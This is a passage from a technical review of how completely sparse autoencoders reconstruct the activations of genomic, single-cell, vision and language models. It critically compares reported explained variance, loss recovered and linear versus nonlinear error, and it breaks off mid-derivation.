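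These numbers are small because Jain and colleagues first scaled the activations to an average length of 1. An activation of that length with 4,096 entries has a mean square of 1/4,096 ≈ 0.00024. If they averaged the error over entries, as is usual, the SAE misses about 20% of the squared length at the last layer and about half at the other three. The true shares would be somewhat lower if activation lengths vary a lot. The FVU would be higher than these shares if the average activation is far from zero.

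The layers with worse reconstruction still gave useful inventories. A classifier on the SAE features separated reads labelled as pathogens from other reads with an AUC of about 0.99 at all four layers. Jain and colleagues also took 50 candidate features at each of two layers and looked up the sequences that activated them most. At layer 16, 30 of the 50 features reliably responded to a single kind of virus, compared with 12 at the last layer. An SAE can evidently do well on the tested concepts while failing to reconstruct half of the activation.

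### HyenaDNA and GenomeOcean

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained an SAE on the third layer of a small version of HyenaDNA, a model of the human genome. They found features for single nucleotides and for the binding sites of several transcription factors. The features had fairly high precision, but their recall varied.

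Guan and colleagues report no reconstruction error, added loss or L0. The missing L0 matters more than it would for a TopK SAE because their L1 penalty doesn't fix the number of active features. With 8,192 features for 256 dimensions, the SAE could have more than 256 features active at a position. Low recall is also hard to interpret. If a feature misses many binding sites, HyenaDNA might not have learned them, other features might cover them, or the signal might be in the reconstruction error.

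*GENOME-FACTORY* (2026), a software library for genomic models, lists GenomeOcean as an example of a model whose activations its SAE tool can analyse, but the paper's SAE results are for a different model, DNABERT-2. The DNABERT-2 SAE has 4,096 features, and the main text gives no reconstruction error for it. One of the two SAE experiments used only 2,000 DNA segments. If the SAE trained on one vector per segment, it had more than twice as many features as training examples, and even a very low training error would be uninformative.

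The second experiment trained a classifier on SAE features to recognise DNA that binds CTCF, a protein that helps organise the genome. The classifier was right 78.8% of the time on a roughly balanced set. *GENOME-FACTORY* doesn't report the same classifier's accuracy on DNABERT-2's original activations, so the remaining errors could come from the model, the SAE or the classifier.

*Decode-gLM* describes SAEs for Nucleotide Transformer, another DNA model, with features for more than 100 kinds of annotation. One feature represented a viral enhancer (a stretch of DNA that boosts a gene's activity), although the model's training data was supposed to exclude viral genomes. The researchers traced this to contamination in the reference databases. The finding does not depend on how much of the activation their SAEs failed to reconstruct.

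### Explained variance in Geneformer and scGPT

For all 30 layers of the two models, Kendiukhov's atlas gives the explained variance, the number of "dead" features (those that never activated on a held-out sample) and the share of features with a database label. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Layer | Variance explained | Dead features | Labelled features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | 0 | 83.9% | 0 | 58.6% |
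| | 4 | 85.3% | 25 | 53.9% |
| | 8 | 80.4% | 22 | 45.4% |
| | 11 | 81.6% | 10 | 56.2% |
| | 16 | 76.9% | 70 | 54.7% |
| | 17 | 76.8% | 28 | 47.0% |
| scGPT | 0 | 92.0% | 21 | 32.7% |
| | 4 | 93.5% | 0 | 30.4% |
| | 7 | 85.7% | 0 | 32.4% |
| | 11 | 88.6% | 0 | 32.0% |

Averaged over all layers, Kendiukhov's SAEs explain 81.7% of the variance in Geneformer's activations and 90.2% in scGPT's. He gives no formula for explained variance, but his SAEs subtract the average activation before encoding, so the baseline is probably the mean.

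A single dominant direction can't inflate Geneformer's figures much. Kendiukhov also reports that the 50 strongest directions together explain only 31–38% of the model's variance, so the strongest explains at most 38%. Content FVU, which excludes that direction, is therefore at most 0.232/0.62 ≈ 0.37 at layer 17, less than twice the total FVU of 0.232.

### Why Geneformer's figure falls with depth

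Geneformer's unexplained variance rises from 14.7% at layer 4 to 23.2% at layer 17. Kendiukhov interprets this as a sign that later layers spread their information more widely, which makes it harder to compress into a fixed-size dictionary.

Every layer had the same 4,608 features with 32 active, so the fixed size alone can't cause the decline. Dead features don't explain it either, since the best layer has 25 and the worst has 28. The activations must change with depth in some way, but we can't tell how from a single SAE setting. Layer 17 might need more than 32 active features per gene, it might contain many rare features that don't fit into a dictionary of 4,608, or some of its variance might not consist of sparse features. Varying the width and the number of active features at layers 4 and 17 would help to separate these explanations.

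The choice of cells is another possible cause of the decline. The Geneformer SAEs were trained on 2,000 cells of K562, a human leukaemia cell line. If later layers mainly represent cell type, that part of the activation would hardly vary within one cell line. The remaining variation would come from subtler differences between similar cells, which may be harder to reconstruct. The decline could then be smaller, or absent, with a mixture of tissues.

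Kendiukhov trained SAEs on such a mixture at layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 for his test of regulatory knowledge, but he doesn't report their explained variance. He says that the K562 SAEs generalise to other tissues, citing features that are more active in some cell types than in others. This is weak evidence about reconstruction, because a feature can respond differently to kidney and lung cells even if the SAE reconstructs both badly.

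The scGPT figures come from immune, kidney and lung cells. Explained variance drops from 93.5% at layer 4 to 85.7% at layer 7, then recovers to 88.6%. This pattern could be due to the varied cells, the different model, or the SAEs' larger training set, which had 3.6 times as many positions.

scGPT's higher average has a simpler likely cause. Kendiukhov suggests that its smaller activations make a fourfold expansion less extreme, but both models have the same fourfold expansion. They differ in how many features are active relative to the size of the activation: 32 active features amount to 6.3% of scGPT's 512 dimensions and only 2.8% of Geneformer's 1,152. The 90.2% and 81.7% therefore don't show that scGPT's activations are easier to describe with sparse features.

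No added loss is reported for either model, although one of Kendiukhov's experiments came close to measuring it. He encoded Geneformer's layer 11 activations with the SAE, set one feature to zero, decoded the result and ran the rest of the model on it. The same run with no feature set to zero would have shown how much the SAE's reconstruction alone degraded the model's output.

### Regulators in simulated data

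An earlier simulation is another reason for caution about Kendiukhov's conclusion that Geneformer has learned little regulatory logic. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) generated artificial gene counts from a hierarchy of hidden variables, trained ordinary autoencoders on the counts, and trained SAEs on the autoencoders' internal vectors.

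SAE features matched the counts and the variables directly above them in the hierarchy almost perfectly. No individual feature represented the variables at the top, even though linear regression could partly recover them from the same internal vectors. The SAEs also did no better than principal component analysis and similar methods at identifying variables.

Real regulators are similarly upstream of gene expression. A model could therefore encode some regulatory information, spread over many features or left in the error, without having a feature that matches any regulator. The simulation is far simpler than a cell, and the top-level variables were also the hardest to recover by regression, so the autoencoders account for only part of the failure. Still, a regulator would probably lack a matching feature whether or not the model encodes information about it.

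"Sparse" can be a loose term in this field. Schuster's SAE for real bone marrow data had an average of 186 active features per cell for an internal vector of only 20 numbers.

### Labels and hub features

Overall, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's have a database label. This share measures something different from explained variance. scGPT has better reconstruction than Geneformer but a smaller share of labeled features. Across Geneformer's 18 layers, the correlation between labeled share and explained variance is only about 0.5.

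In the four layers that Kendiukhov checked, 95–98.5% of the unlabelled features tend to be active together with labelled ones. He is cautious about this result because he had sorted almost all the features in each layer into just 6 to 12 groups, so an unlabelled feature would almost inevitably share a group with labelled ones.

In a follow-up study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined which features matter most to the rest of the model. He took the 4,065 features at layer 5 of Geneformer that were active often enough to test, set each one to zero in 20 cells, and recorded which features at layers 6, 11 and 17 changed substantially. This gave about 1.39 million links. The median feature had 284 links, but 72 features had more than 1,000. Kendiukhov calls the most connected features hubs.

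Eight of the top 20 hubs have no label. This is slightly fewer than expected by chance, because 53.8% of all the features Kendiukhov traced have a label, so about nine of 20 features chosen at random would lack one. His numbers therefore don't support his claim of a sharp contrast between the hubs and the features as a whole, or his conclusion that the circuit is "dominated by unannotated hub features". The result does show that having a label is a poor guide to importance. His previous study traced only 30 well-labelled features per layer, and that method would have missed all eight unlabelled hubs, including the third most connected feature in the layer.

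The new map, which Kendiukhov describes as the complete computational graph of layer 5, contains only links between SAE features. Reconstruction error accounts for about 15% of the variance at layer 5 and 17–23% at the three later layers. If Geneformer carries an important signal in this error, the map would miss it, because there was no feature to set to zero at layer 5 and none to register the change at the later layers.

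## Reported figures for vision models

Reconstruction figures are easier to find for vision models than for protein or genomic ones, and one set allows a comparison between models. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained SAEs on twelve vision transformers. CLIP and SigLIP2 were trained to match images to text, DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images, and DeiT3 was trained to classify labelled ones. All twelve SAEs are BatchTopK, with 32 features per dimension of the activation and about 30 active features per patch. Ro and colleagues scored them on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

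| Encoder | FVU, all patches | FVU, outlier patches | L0, outlier patches | Cosine, all patches | 1 − cosine² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 13.2 | 0.948 | 0.10 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.039 | 0.001 | 7.3 | 0.911 | 0.17 |
| SigLIP2-L | 0.042 | 0.001 | 13.6 | 0.925 | 0.14 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.062 | 0.002 | 28.7 | 0.912 | 0.17 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 13.1 | 0.923 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 0.115 | 0.028 | 16.4 | 0.913 | 0.17 |
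| DINOv2-L | 0.115 | 0.001 | 15.3 | 0.917 | 0.16 |
| SigLIP2-G | 0.116 | 0.001 | 10.2 | 0.918 | 0.16 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.123 | 0.081 | 20.3 | 0.941 | 0.11 |
| DeiT3-L | 0.170 | 0.096 | 16.1 | 0.930 | 0.14 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.176 | 0.042 | 14.2 | 0.873 | 0.24 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.215 | 0.101 | 10.2 | 0.900 | 0.19 |

The letters S, B, L and G stand for small, base, large and giant. The last column is calculated from the cosine and gives the smallest share of the squared length that a reconstruction with that cosine can leave unexplained.

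### Why outlier patches score so well

Ro and colleagues count a patch as an outlier if the norm of its activation exceeds a threshold they chose for each model. In every encoder, the SAE reconstructs these patches better than the average patch, and in DINOv2 and SigLIP2 it reconstructs them almost perfectly.

One reason is that fitting the longest activations reduces squared error the most, as with massive activations in language models. The outliers are also easy to fit. BatchTopK uses the same threshold for every patch, so a very long activation should push many features over it, but an outlier in DINOv2-B activates only about seven. The outliers probably all point in much the same direction, which a few features can cover.

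A good score on outliers is also weak evidence of how well the SAE captures what a patch shows. When Ro and colleagues shifted the crop of an image by one patch, the outliers appeared in different places, although the part of the image in both crops was identical.

To see what outliers do to the average, let $s$ be their share of the total variance. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{all}} = s\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outlier}} + (1-s)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

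Ro and colleagues don't report $s$, but the average cosine gives a rough estimate because it weights every patch equally. For DINOv2-B, it implies that the SAE misses at least about 17% of the squared length of a typical patch. If FVU on ordinary patches is at least 0.17, the outliers must hold more than three-quarters of the variance for the overall FVU to be 0.039.

Much of the ranking in the table therefore comes from the outliers. DeiT3-B has 5.5 times the FVU of DINOv2-B, but the SAEs miss at least 19% of a typical patch in DeiT3-B and at least 17% in DINOv2-B. DeiT3-S has four times the FVU of SigLIP2-B and almost the same cosine. DeiT3's outliers are harder to reconstruct, so they lower its average FVU less. CLIP-L/14 has the worst cosine of the twelve models.

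The cosine is also biased, because it is higher when the SAE reproduces the average activation, so the FVU of ordinary patches is probably higher than the last column suggests. Delisle and Tan's content FVU of 0.343 for DINOv2-base, which excludes one dominant direction, supports this.

The figures are weak evidence that reconstruction gets worse with model size. In SigLIP2, FVU rises from 0.030 to 0.116 as the models get larger, but cosine similarity falls only from 0.948 to 0.918. DINOv2 shows no steady trend, and Ro and colleagues used the second-to-last layer for two of the DINOv2 models and the last layer for the third, so differences between them may not reflect size alone.

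### Full loss recovery with 68% of the variance

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues published two papers in 2025 that give both explained variance and loss for SAEs with 49,152 features. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* studies CLIP-B/32, and *Prisma* releases SAEs for every layer of CLIP-B/32 and of DINO, an older relative of DINOv2. The table shows a few of these SAEs, with losses in nats. The class token is an extra position that collects information about the whole image, and an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

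| Source | SAE trained on | Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Intact loss | Spliced loss | Ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering CLIP* | CLIP, patches | 2 | 64 | 68% | 6.762 | 6.762 | 6.908 | 100.0% |
| *Steering CLIP* | CLIP, MLP output | 1 | 250 | 82% | 3.414 | 4.521 | 16.305 | 91.4% |
| *Steering CLIP* | CLIP, MLP output | 3 | 417 | 78% | 3.415 | 3.497 | 4.581 | 92.9% |
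| *Prisma* | CLIP, class token | 11 | 64 | 84% | 6.762 | 6.758 | 6.909 | 103.0% |
| *Prisma* | CLIP, MLP output | 11 | 748 | 90% | 6.762 | 6.759 | 6.768 | 135.8% |
| *Prisma* | DINO, all tokens | 8 | 530 | 90% | 1.886 | 1.979 | 7.132 | 98.2% |
| *Prisma* | DINO, all tokens | 9 | 1,105 | 99% | 1.885 | 1.894 | 7.078 | 99.8% |

The SAE in the top row leaves 32% of the variance unexplained but recovers all of the loss. The ablated loss of 6.908 is ln 1,000, the loss from guessing uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The intact loss is only 0.146 nats lower, equivalent to giving the correct class a probability of 0.116% instead of 0.1%.

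CLIP classifies images far better than you would expect from the reported losses. It chooses the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector, and it normally multiplies the similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities. The losses appear to have been calculated without this factor, which would make the probabilities almost equal even when the similarities differ by 0.1 or 0.2.

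A loss on this scale may barely change when CLIP's answer goes from right to wrong. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the correct label, "tabby cat", and 0.29 to "tiger cat", and the reconstruction raises the similarity to "tiger cat" to 0.31. CLIP now misclassifies the image, but the loss rises by only about 0.00002 nats. If the same thing happened to every image, accuracy would drop to zero, but loss recovered would still be 99.98%.

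The narrow range doesn't explain another figure from Joseph and colleagues, a cosine of 1.0 between CLIP's output with and without the reconstruction, at every layer including the last. If they rounded to one decimal place, any cosine above 0.95 would appear as 1.0. Or they may have replaced the patches and left the class token alone. CLIP computes its output from the class token, so after the last layer the patches can't affect it, and even a terrible reconstruction of them would get a perfect score.

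Scores above 100% also need cautious interpretation. In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues suggest that SAEs may remove noise from the class token, because some reconstructions lower the loss. At layer 11, the loss falls by 0.004 nats. Increasing every difference between similarities by 3% would lower it by the same amount without changing any prediction. The score of 135.8% comes from an MLP output whose removal raises the loss by only 0.006 nats.

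The two MLP rows from *Steering CLIP* have nearly the same loss recovered, at 91.4% and 92.9%, but the SAE at layer 1 adds 1.11 nats of loss and the SAE at layer 3 adds 0.08. The percentages are close because removing the layer 1 output increases the loss so much that 1.11 nats is small by comparison.

### Explaining 99% with over a thousand features

DINO's losses span a more useful range, about 5 nats, but its best scores come from SAEs that are hardly sparse. At layers 9 and 11, they explain 99% of the variance with 1,105 and 1,085 active features per token. Both counts exceed the activation's 768 dimensions, the same problem as in the SAEs for the smallest ESM-2. Using the inventory to understand one patch would mean reading over a thousand labels.

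Joseph and colleagues suggest that images may be inherently denser than text, so that vision SAEs need more active features. In their own SAEs, both the number of active features and the variance explained depend heavily on the sparsity penalty. For CLIP's patches, the layer 9 SAE, with a penalty of 0.00000009, used 855 features and explained 99% of the variance, while the layer 10 SAE, with a penalty of 0.0001, used 89 and explained 72%. At layer 2, an SAE with 718 active features explained 91%, compared with 68% for the one with 64. These comparisons show that the near-perfect scores depend on giving up sparsity, but they don't settle whether images are denser than text.

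### Whole-image and patch activations

The CLIP dictionaries also allow a fairly clean comparison between the class token and the patches, because the model, the width and the number of active features (64) are the same for both.

| Layer | Variance explained, class token | Variance explained, patches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 68% |
| 5 | 93% | 69% |
| 7 | 90% | 79% |
| 9 | 85% | 83% |
| 11 | 84% | 78% |

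The class token's large lead in the early layers mostly reflects how little information it holds there. It starts as the same vector for every image and picks up information from the patches as it passes through the layers. At layer 2, only 5.5% of the features in its dictionary are ever active, compared with 99% at layer 9, where the lead has almost disappeared. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for DINOv2, where SAEs extracted almost nothing from the class token in the early layers.

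The class token's better reconstruction score doesn't make it a better place than the patches to check whether a feature is absent. A small object in the corner of a photograph may be obvious in the activations of its own patches but undetectable in the class token. An inventory of the class token would then have no entry for the object, however low the reconstruction error.

### Accuracy with reconstructions

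Classification accuracy avoids the scaling problem in CLIP's loss. Chatzoudis and colleagues measured it by replacing the class token at CLIP's last layer with its SAE reconstruction and classifying images as usual. They trained a separate SAE for each dataset. Each SAE had 3,072 features, of which 64 were active for CLIP-B/32 and 256 for CLIP-B/16.

| Dataset | CLIP-B/32, original | Reconstructed | CLIP-B/16, original | Reconstructed |
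|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images of objects) | 61.1% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 51.8% | 48.1% | 55.1% | 51.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | 36.3% | 61.1% | 54.8% |

The accuracy losses range from 0.5 to 20 percentage points, although FVU was always between about 0.12 and 0.30. FVU in that range is evidently a poor guide to how much a reconstruction reduces accuracy. Missing information does not always explain the loss. Multiplying the active features by 1.5 before decoding raised CLIP-B/32's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 62.7%, above the original, but only to 39.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

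Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained one SAE on all three datasets together. For both CLIP-B/32 and CLIP-B/16, its FVU was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.93 on the birds. An FVU of 1.93 means the squared error was almost twice what it would be if the SAE returned the mean bird activation for every image. Birds made up only about 4% of the training images, and pictures of birds resemble each other, so errors that are small relative to the variation across all images are large relative to the differences between species. The SAEs trained only on birds did not have this problem. An inventory from the shared SAE could easily contain a feature for "bird" but none that separates one gull from another, even though CLIP's activations often distinguish them.

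Sparse autoencoders often reconstructed images from new sources poorly too. Chatzoudis and colleagues set an FVU threshold that only 1% of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images exceeded. More than 99% of aircraft, food and bird photographs exceeded it. Only 14% of satellite images did, so unfamiliar subject matter doesn't always lead to a bad reconstruction.

### Accuracy tests that leave the reconstruction out

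Olson and colleagues trained one linear classifier on SAE features and another on the original activations. Both inputs came from the last layer's whole-image vector. They compared the classifiers on ImageNet and on four other datasets with the same classes but different kinds of images.

| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 features | CLIP | CLIP features | ResNet | ResNet features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
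| ImageNet | 83.2% | 83.8% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 80.1% | 78.3% |
| New photographs | 75.0% | 75.5% | 70.2% | 72.5% | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Sketches | 62.2% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 53.8% | 28.8% | 25.4% |
| Hard natural images | 58.2% | 61.8% | 42.1% | 39.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Art and cartoons | 75.2% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 55.8% | 27.3% | 23.2% |

Outside ImageNet, accuracy with SAE features rose in five of the twelve comparisons and fell in seven, and DINOv2 lost almost 9 points on art and cartoons. These results are more mixed than Olson and colleagues' conclusion that SAE features improve generalisation to unfamiliar images. They note that more tuning might have helped the classifiers on the original activations.

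Even a clear improvement in classification wouldn't show that the reconstruction is complete. The classifier reads the features, which are at least eight times as numerous as the original dimensions, and having more inputs can make classes easier to separate. A drop is more informative because the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the features, so any linear classifier on the reconstruction can be rewritten as one on the features. If the best linear classifier on the features does worse than the best one on the original activations, the reconstruction has lost useful information. Performance fell on all five tests for ResNet, an older type of image model, although poor training of the classifier could have contributed.

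Experiments that remove features usually keep the reconstruction error, so they don't test the reconstruction. For example, Ro and colleagues sorted features by how far their activity moved when the crop shifted. They subtracted the contribution of the stable, local features from the original patch activations and trained a classifier on the remainder, which included the reconstruction error. In CLIP-B/16, this lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9% and more than halved the score for labelling every pixel. In CLIP-L/14, subtracting 27,887 of the 32,768 features lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 80.8% to 78.3%.

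Ro and colleagues attribute the accuracy that survives to the remaining features. But the classifier's input also included the whole reconstruction error, which could contain some of the class information. Training the same classifier on what was left after subtracting the contributions of all the features would have shown how much.

The feature-removal experiments in *Steering CLIP* may have the same limitation. When Joseph and colleagues removed random features from their 64-feature SAEs, accuracy at recognising gender in photographs of celebrities was 92.78% at all twelve layers, the same as for the intact model. One would expect this if they had added the reconstruction error back.

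### K-SVD dictionaries

An SAE is only one way to find a dictionary, so some of its error could be a failure of the method. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, tested this by speeding up K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006 that alternates between two steps:

1. With the dictionary fixed, choose features for each activation one at a time. Take the feature that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on the remainder until $k$ features are in use.
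2. Go through the dictionary and change each feature's direction to fit, as well as possible, what the other features leave unexplained on the activations that use it.

They compared it with TopK SAEs on DINOv2's class token. Both dictionaries had 4,096 features.

| Model | Active features | Unexplained, SAE | Unexplained, K-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 16 | 25.1% | 19.9% |
| | 32 | 18.8% | 12.5% |
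| | 64 | 13.4% | 5.8% |
| DINOv2-B | 16 | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| | 32 | 20.6% | 18.3% |
| | 64 | 16.7% | 12.6% |

Valentin and colleagues suggest that both methods may be close to the best possible, because their results are broadly similar here and on language models. That is plausible for DINOv2-B with 16 or 32 features, but hard to reconcile with the result for DINOv2-S with 64 features, where K-SVD leaves less than half as much variance unexplained as the other method.

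K-SVD has an advantage in this comparison. About half of its feature strengths are negative, compared with 5% for the SAE, so one K-SVD feature can represent two opposite directions. Its 4,096 features can represent up to 8,192 directions, each of which would need its own feature in an ordinary SAE. Valentin and colleagues also used K-SVD's step-by-step procedure to choose the features for both dictionaries. This isolates the quality of the dictionaries, but the SAE column doesn't show how well the SAE's own encoder would have done.

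K-SVD reconstructed better, but the SAE did better in all six settings when Valentin and colleagues picked the single most useful feature for recognising each ImageNet class. For DINOv2-B with 32 active features, the SAE's accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 89.3% for K-SVD.

### Which figures can be compared

Three of these studies use SAEs with about 30 active features on DINOv2-base. The share of variance left unexplained is 1.3% in Delisle and Tan, 3.9% in Ro et al. and 20.6% in Valentin et al. The SAE with the highest figure isn't necessarily the worst. Outlier patches hold most of the variance in the first two studies, whereas Valentin et al. score the class token and average over dimensions, so no single direction can dominate the score. The SAEs also differ in layer and width.

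Readers can compare the twelve encoders with each other, preferably by cosine, and the SAE and K-SVD columns within a row. The CLIP figures for the class token and the patches are also close enough to compare. Losses from *Steering CLIP* and *Prisma* are comparable only where the intact and ablated losses match. Olson and colleagues show reconstruction error only in plots, as mean squared error not divided by the variance.

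## Finding out what the unexplained part consists of

Explained variance and added loss measure how large the unexplained part is but don't identify its contents. It could contain features that a wider dictionary would include, signals that a sparse dictionary represents badly, or errors the SAE makes on features it already has. The first possibility matters most to someone who has failed to find a concept in an inventory, because the concept could be among the features left out.

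### The constant term in the scaling law

The question dates from 2024, when Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors. For $n$ features with $k$ active, they found

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

Here $L$ is an FVU on activations scaled to the same length. Only the first term contains $n$, so only that term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. With 64 active features, the formula gives:

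| Width | Shrinking term | Constant term | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.187 | 0.188 | 0.374 |
| 16.8 million | 0.074 | 0.188 | 0.261 |
| 17.2 billion | 0.020 | 0.188 | 0.207 |

The last row is an extrapolation to a thousand times the size of the largest trained SAE. If the formula holds that far, about 19% of the variance stays unexplained no matter how wide the dictionary is.

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a constant and suggested unstructured noise in the activations as one possible cause. But the constant falls from 0.199 with 32 active SAE features to 0.177 with 128, so it isn't purely a property of GPT-4. A true constant is also hard to distinguish from a term that falls very slowly.

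### How to split the error

Engels and colleagues looked at the error itself and measured how much of it a linear map could predict from the original activation. Their procedure needs only the model and its SAEs:

1. Collect activations. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct unusually well. This left about 247,000 activations.
2. Run the SAE on each activation $\mathbf{x}$ and subtract the reconstruction to get the error $\mathbf{e}$.
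3. On 150,000 of the activations, use least squares to fit a matrix $B$ and an offset $\mathbf{c}$ that predict $\mathbf{e}$ from $\mathbf{x}$.
4. On the other 97,000, compute the linear error $B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}$ and subtract it from $\mathbf{e}$ to get the nonlinear error. The $R^2$ of the prediction is the linear share of the error's variance.
5. Divide the mean squared nonlinear error by the variance of the activations. The result is the nonlinear FVU.
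6. Repeat with SAEs of different widths but the same L0, using the same activations.

If $R^2$ pools all dimensions, the quantities are related by

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = (1-R^2)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}$$

If half the variance in an SAE's error is linearly predictable, a total FVU of 0.30 leaves a nonlinear FVU of 0.15. Engels and colleagues averaged $R^2$ over dimensions instead, so this relationship is only approximate for their figures.

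In the toy protein model introduced earlier, the SAE ignores the fourth number, which marks zinc binding. The error on every residue is just that number, so $B$ predicts it perfectly and the nonlinear FVU is zero. But if the SAE had a zinc feature that switched on only above some threshold, the error would rise with the zinc signal and then drop suddenly. No linear map can reproduce that drop, so part of the error would be nonlinear.

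Linear error can come from shrinkage rather than missing features. A reconstruction that points in the right direction but is 10% too short leaves an error of $0.1\mathbf{x}$, which is linear in the activation $\mathbf{x}$. The Gemma Scope reconstructions that Engels and colleagues studied are about 10% shorter than the activations. But the predicted error had a cosine of about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage can account for at most about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length.

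### Results on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

The linear map predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error across SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It predicted less for wider SAEs and for those with more active features.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0, and nearly all the improvement came from the linear part. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern on individual tokens. In four other Gemma layers, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, although few SAEs were available there. They left Llama 3.1 8B out of these experiments because its SAEs were available at only one L0 and two widths per layer. The evidence for a constant nonlinear error therefore comes from two middle layers of closely related models.

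The size of the error is even easier to predict than its direction. In Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma models, a linear probe on the activation accounted for 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Wide and narrow SAEs had large errors on mostly the same tokens, so a wider dictionary may not help with a concept that appears on badly reconstructed inputs.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ in kind. They took an SAE whose two errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each error. The new SAEs had an FVU of 0.54 on the linear error and 0.59 on the nonlinear error. Features from the nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test.

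A dictionary could explain 41% of the nonlinear error and 46% of the linear error. This difference is small, so the nonlinear part may contain features. But neither figure is strong evidence of real features, since an SAE with a frozen random decoder explained 43% of the variance of Gemma-2-2B's ordinary activations.

Both parts matter to the model, since adding either one back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size.

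### Features that the SAE has not learned

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources: features missing from the dictionary, dense signals that no small set of features can represent, and mistakes the SAE introduces on features it does have. They suggest the linear error comes mostly from missing features and dense signals, and the nonlinear error mostly from mistakes.

They tested this by treating an SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations. They could then hide some of the features, add known amounts of noise and check whether the split recovered those amounts. It did, with correlations of 0.98 for noise in the activations and 0.90 for noise in the reconstructions.

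The method failed on a simpler artificial case. Engels and colleagues built each activation by adding about 100 vectors from a set of 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions. They then removed some vectors to imitate an incomplete dictionary. The nonlinear error should have been zero, because the activations contained no noise and the imitation SAE added no error of its own. But it was above zero, and it was largest when they had removed an intermediate number of vectors.

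A short calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose the missing features carry a share $f$ of the variance and are spread over the same directions as the features in the dictionary. The best linear map can then only multiply the whole activation by $f$, which leaves

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = f(1-f)$$

If half the variance is missing, the nonlinear FVU is 0.25, even though the error consists entirely of ordinary features. A linear map can isolate a missing feature only if other features contribute little along its direction.

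Rare features are especially hard for a linear map to isolate. Suppose a missing feature has strength $s$ and is active on a fraction $p$ of positions, while other features add unrelated variation with variance $v$ along its direction. The share of the missing feature's variance that a linear map can predict is

$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)s^2}{p(1-p)s^2+v}$$

With $s=10$, $v=1$ and one active position in 10,000, this is about 1%, and the other 99% counts as nonlinear error. Yet a threshold would easily detect the feature, because its strength is ten times the standard deviation of the interference. The rare features that Olah originally called dark matter could therefore be mostly in the nonlinear part, so a large nonlinear error doesn't mean that no features are left to find.

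The error stays flat as the dictionaries get wider, which limits this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Features that wider dictionaries gradually learn can't produce a constant error, since $f(1-f)$ falls as $f$ drops below a half. But features too rare for any of the dictionaries to learn would be missing at every width, so they would produce a constant error. The widest Gemma Scope dictionaries have about a million features.

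### Encoder mistakes and the price of sparsity

An SAE's dictionary can contain the right features for an activation while its encoder selects the wrong ones, because the encoder scores every feature in a single step. Engels and colleagues tested how much error this adds by keeping the dictionary fixed and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that selects features one at a time and adjusts their strengths as it goes. With the same number of active features, total FVU fell by only 3–5%, and nonlinear FVU hardly changed.

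The encoder is therefore unlikely to be the source of most of the error in those SAEs. The test is incomplete, because gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best combination of features and the dictionary was trained to suit its original encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changed both the encoder and the dictionary by training SAEs that choose features sequentially. These SAEs explained more variance at similar sparsity on four vision models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, though some of that gain probably comes from a better dictionary.

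Inventories for other parts of the model contain some of the missing information. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE reconstructions from the components that feed into the layer predicted up to about 10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear error. A researcher who can't find a concept at one layer may therefore find it in the inventories of the components before it.

The training objective can also leave an error that no encoder or extra width would remove. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses the best possible dictionary when the loss is the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths. Under that loss, adding a feature with unit direction $\mathbf{w}$ at a small strength $z$ changes the loss by approximately

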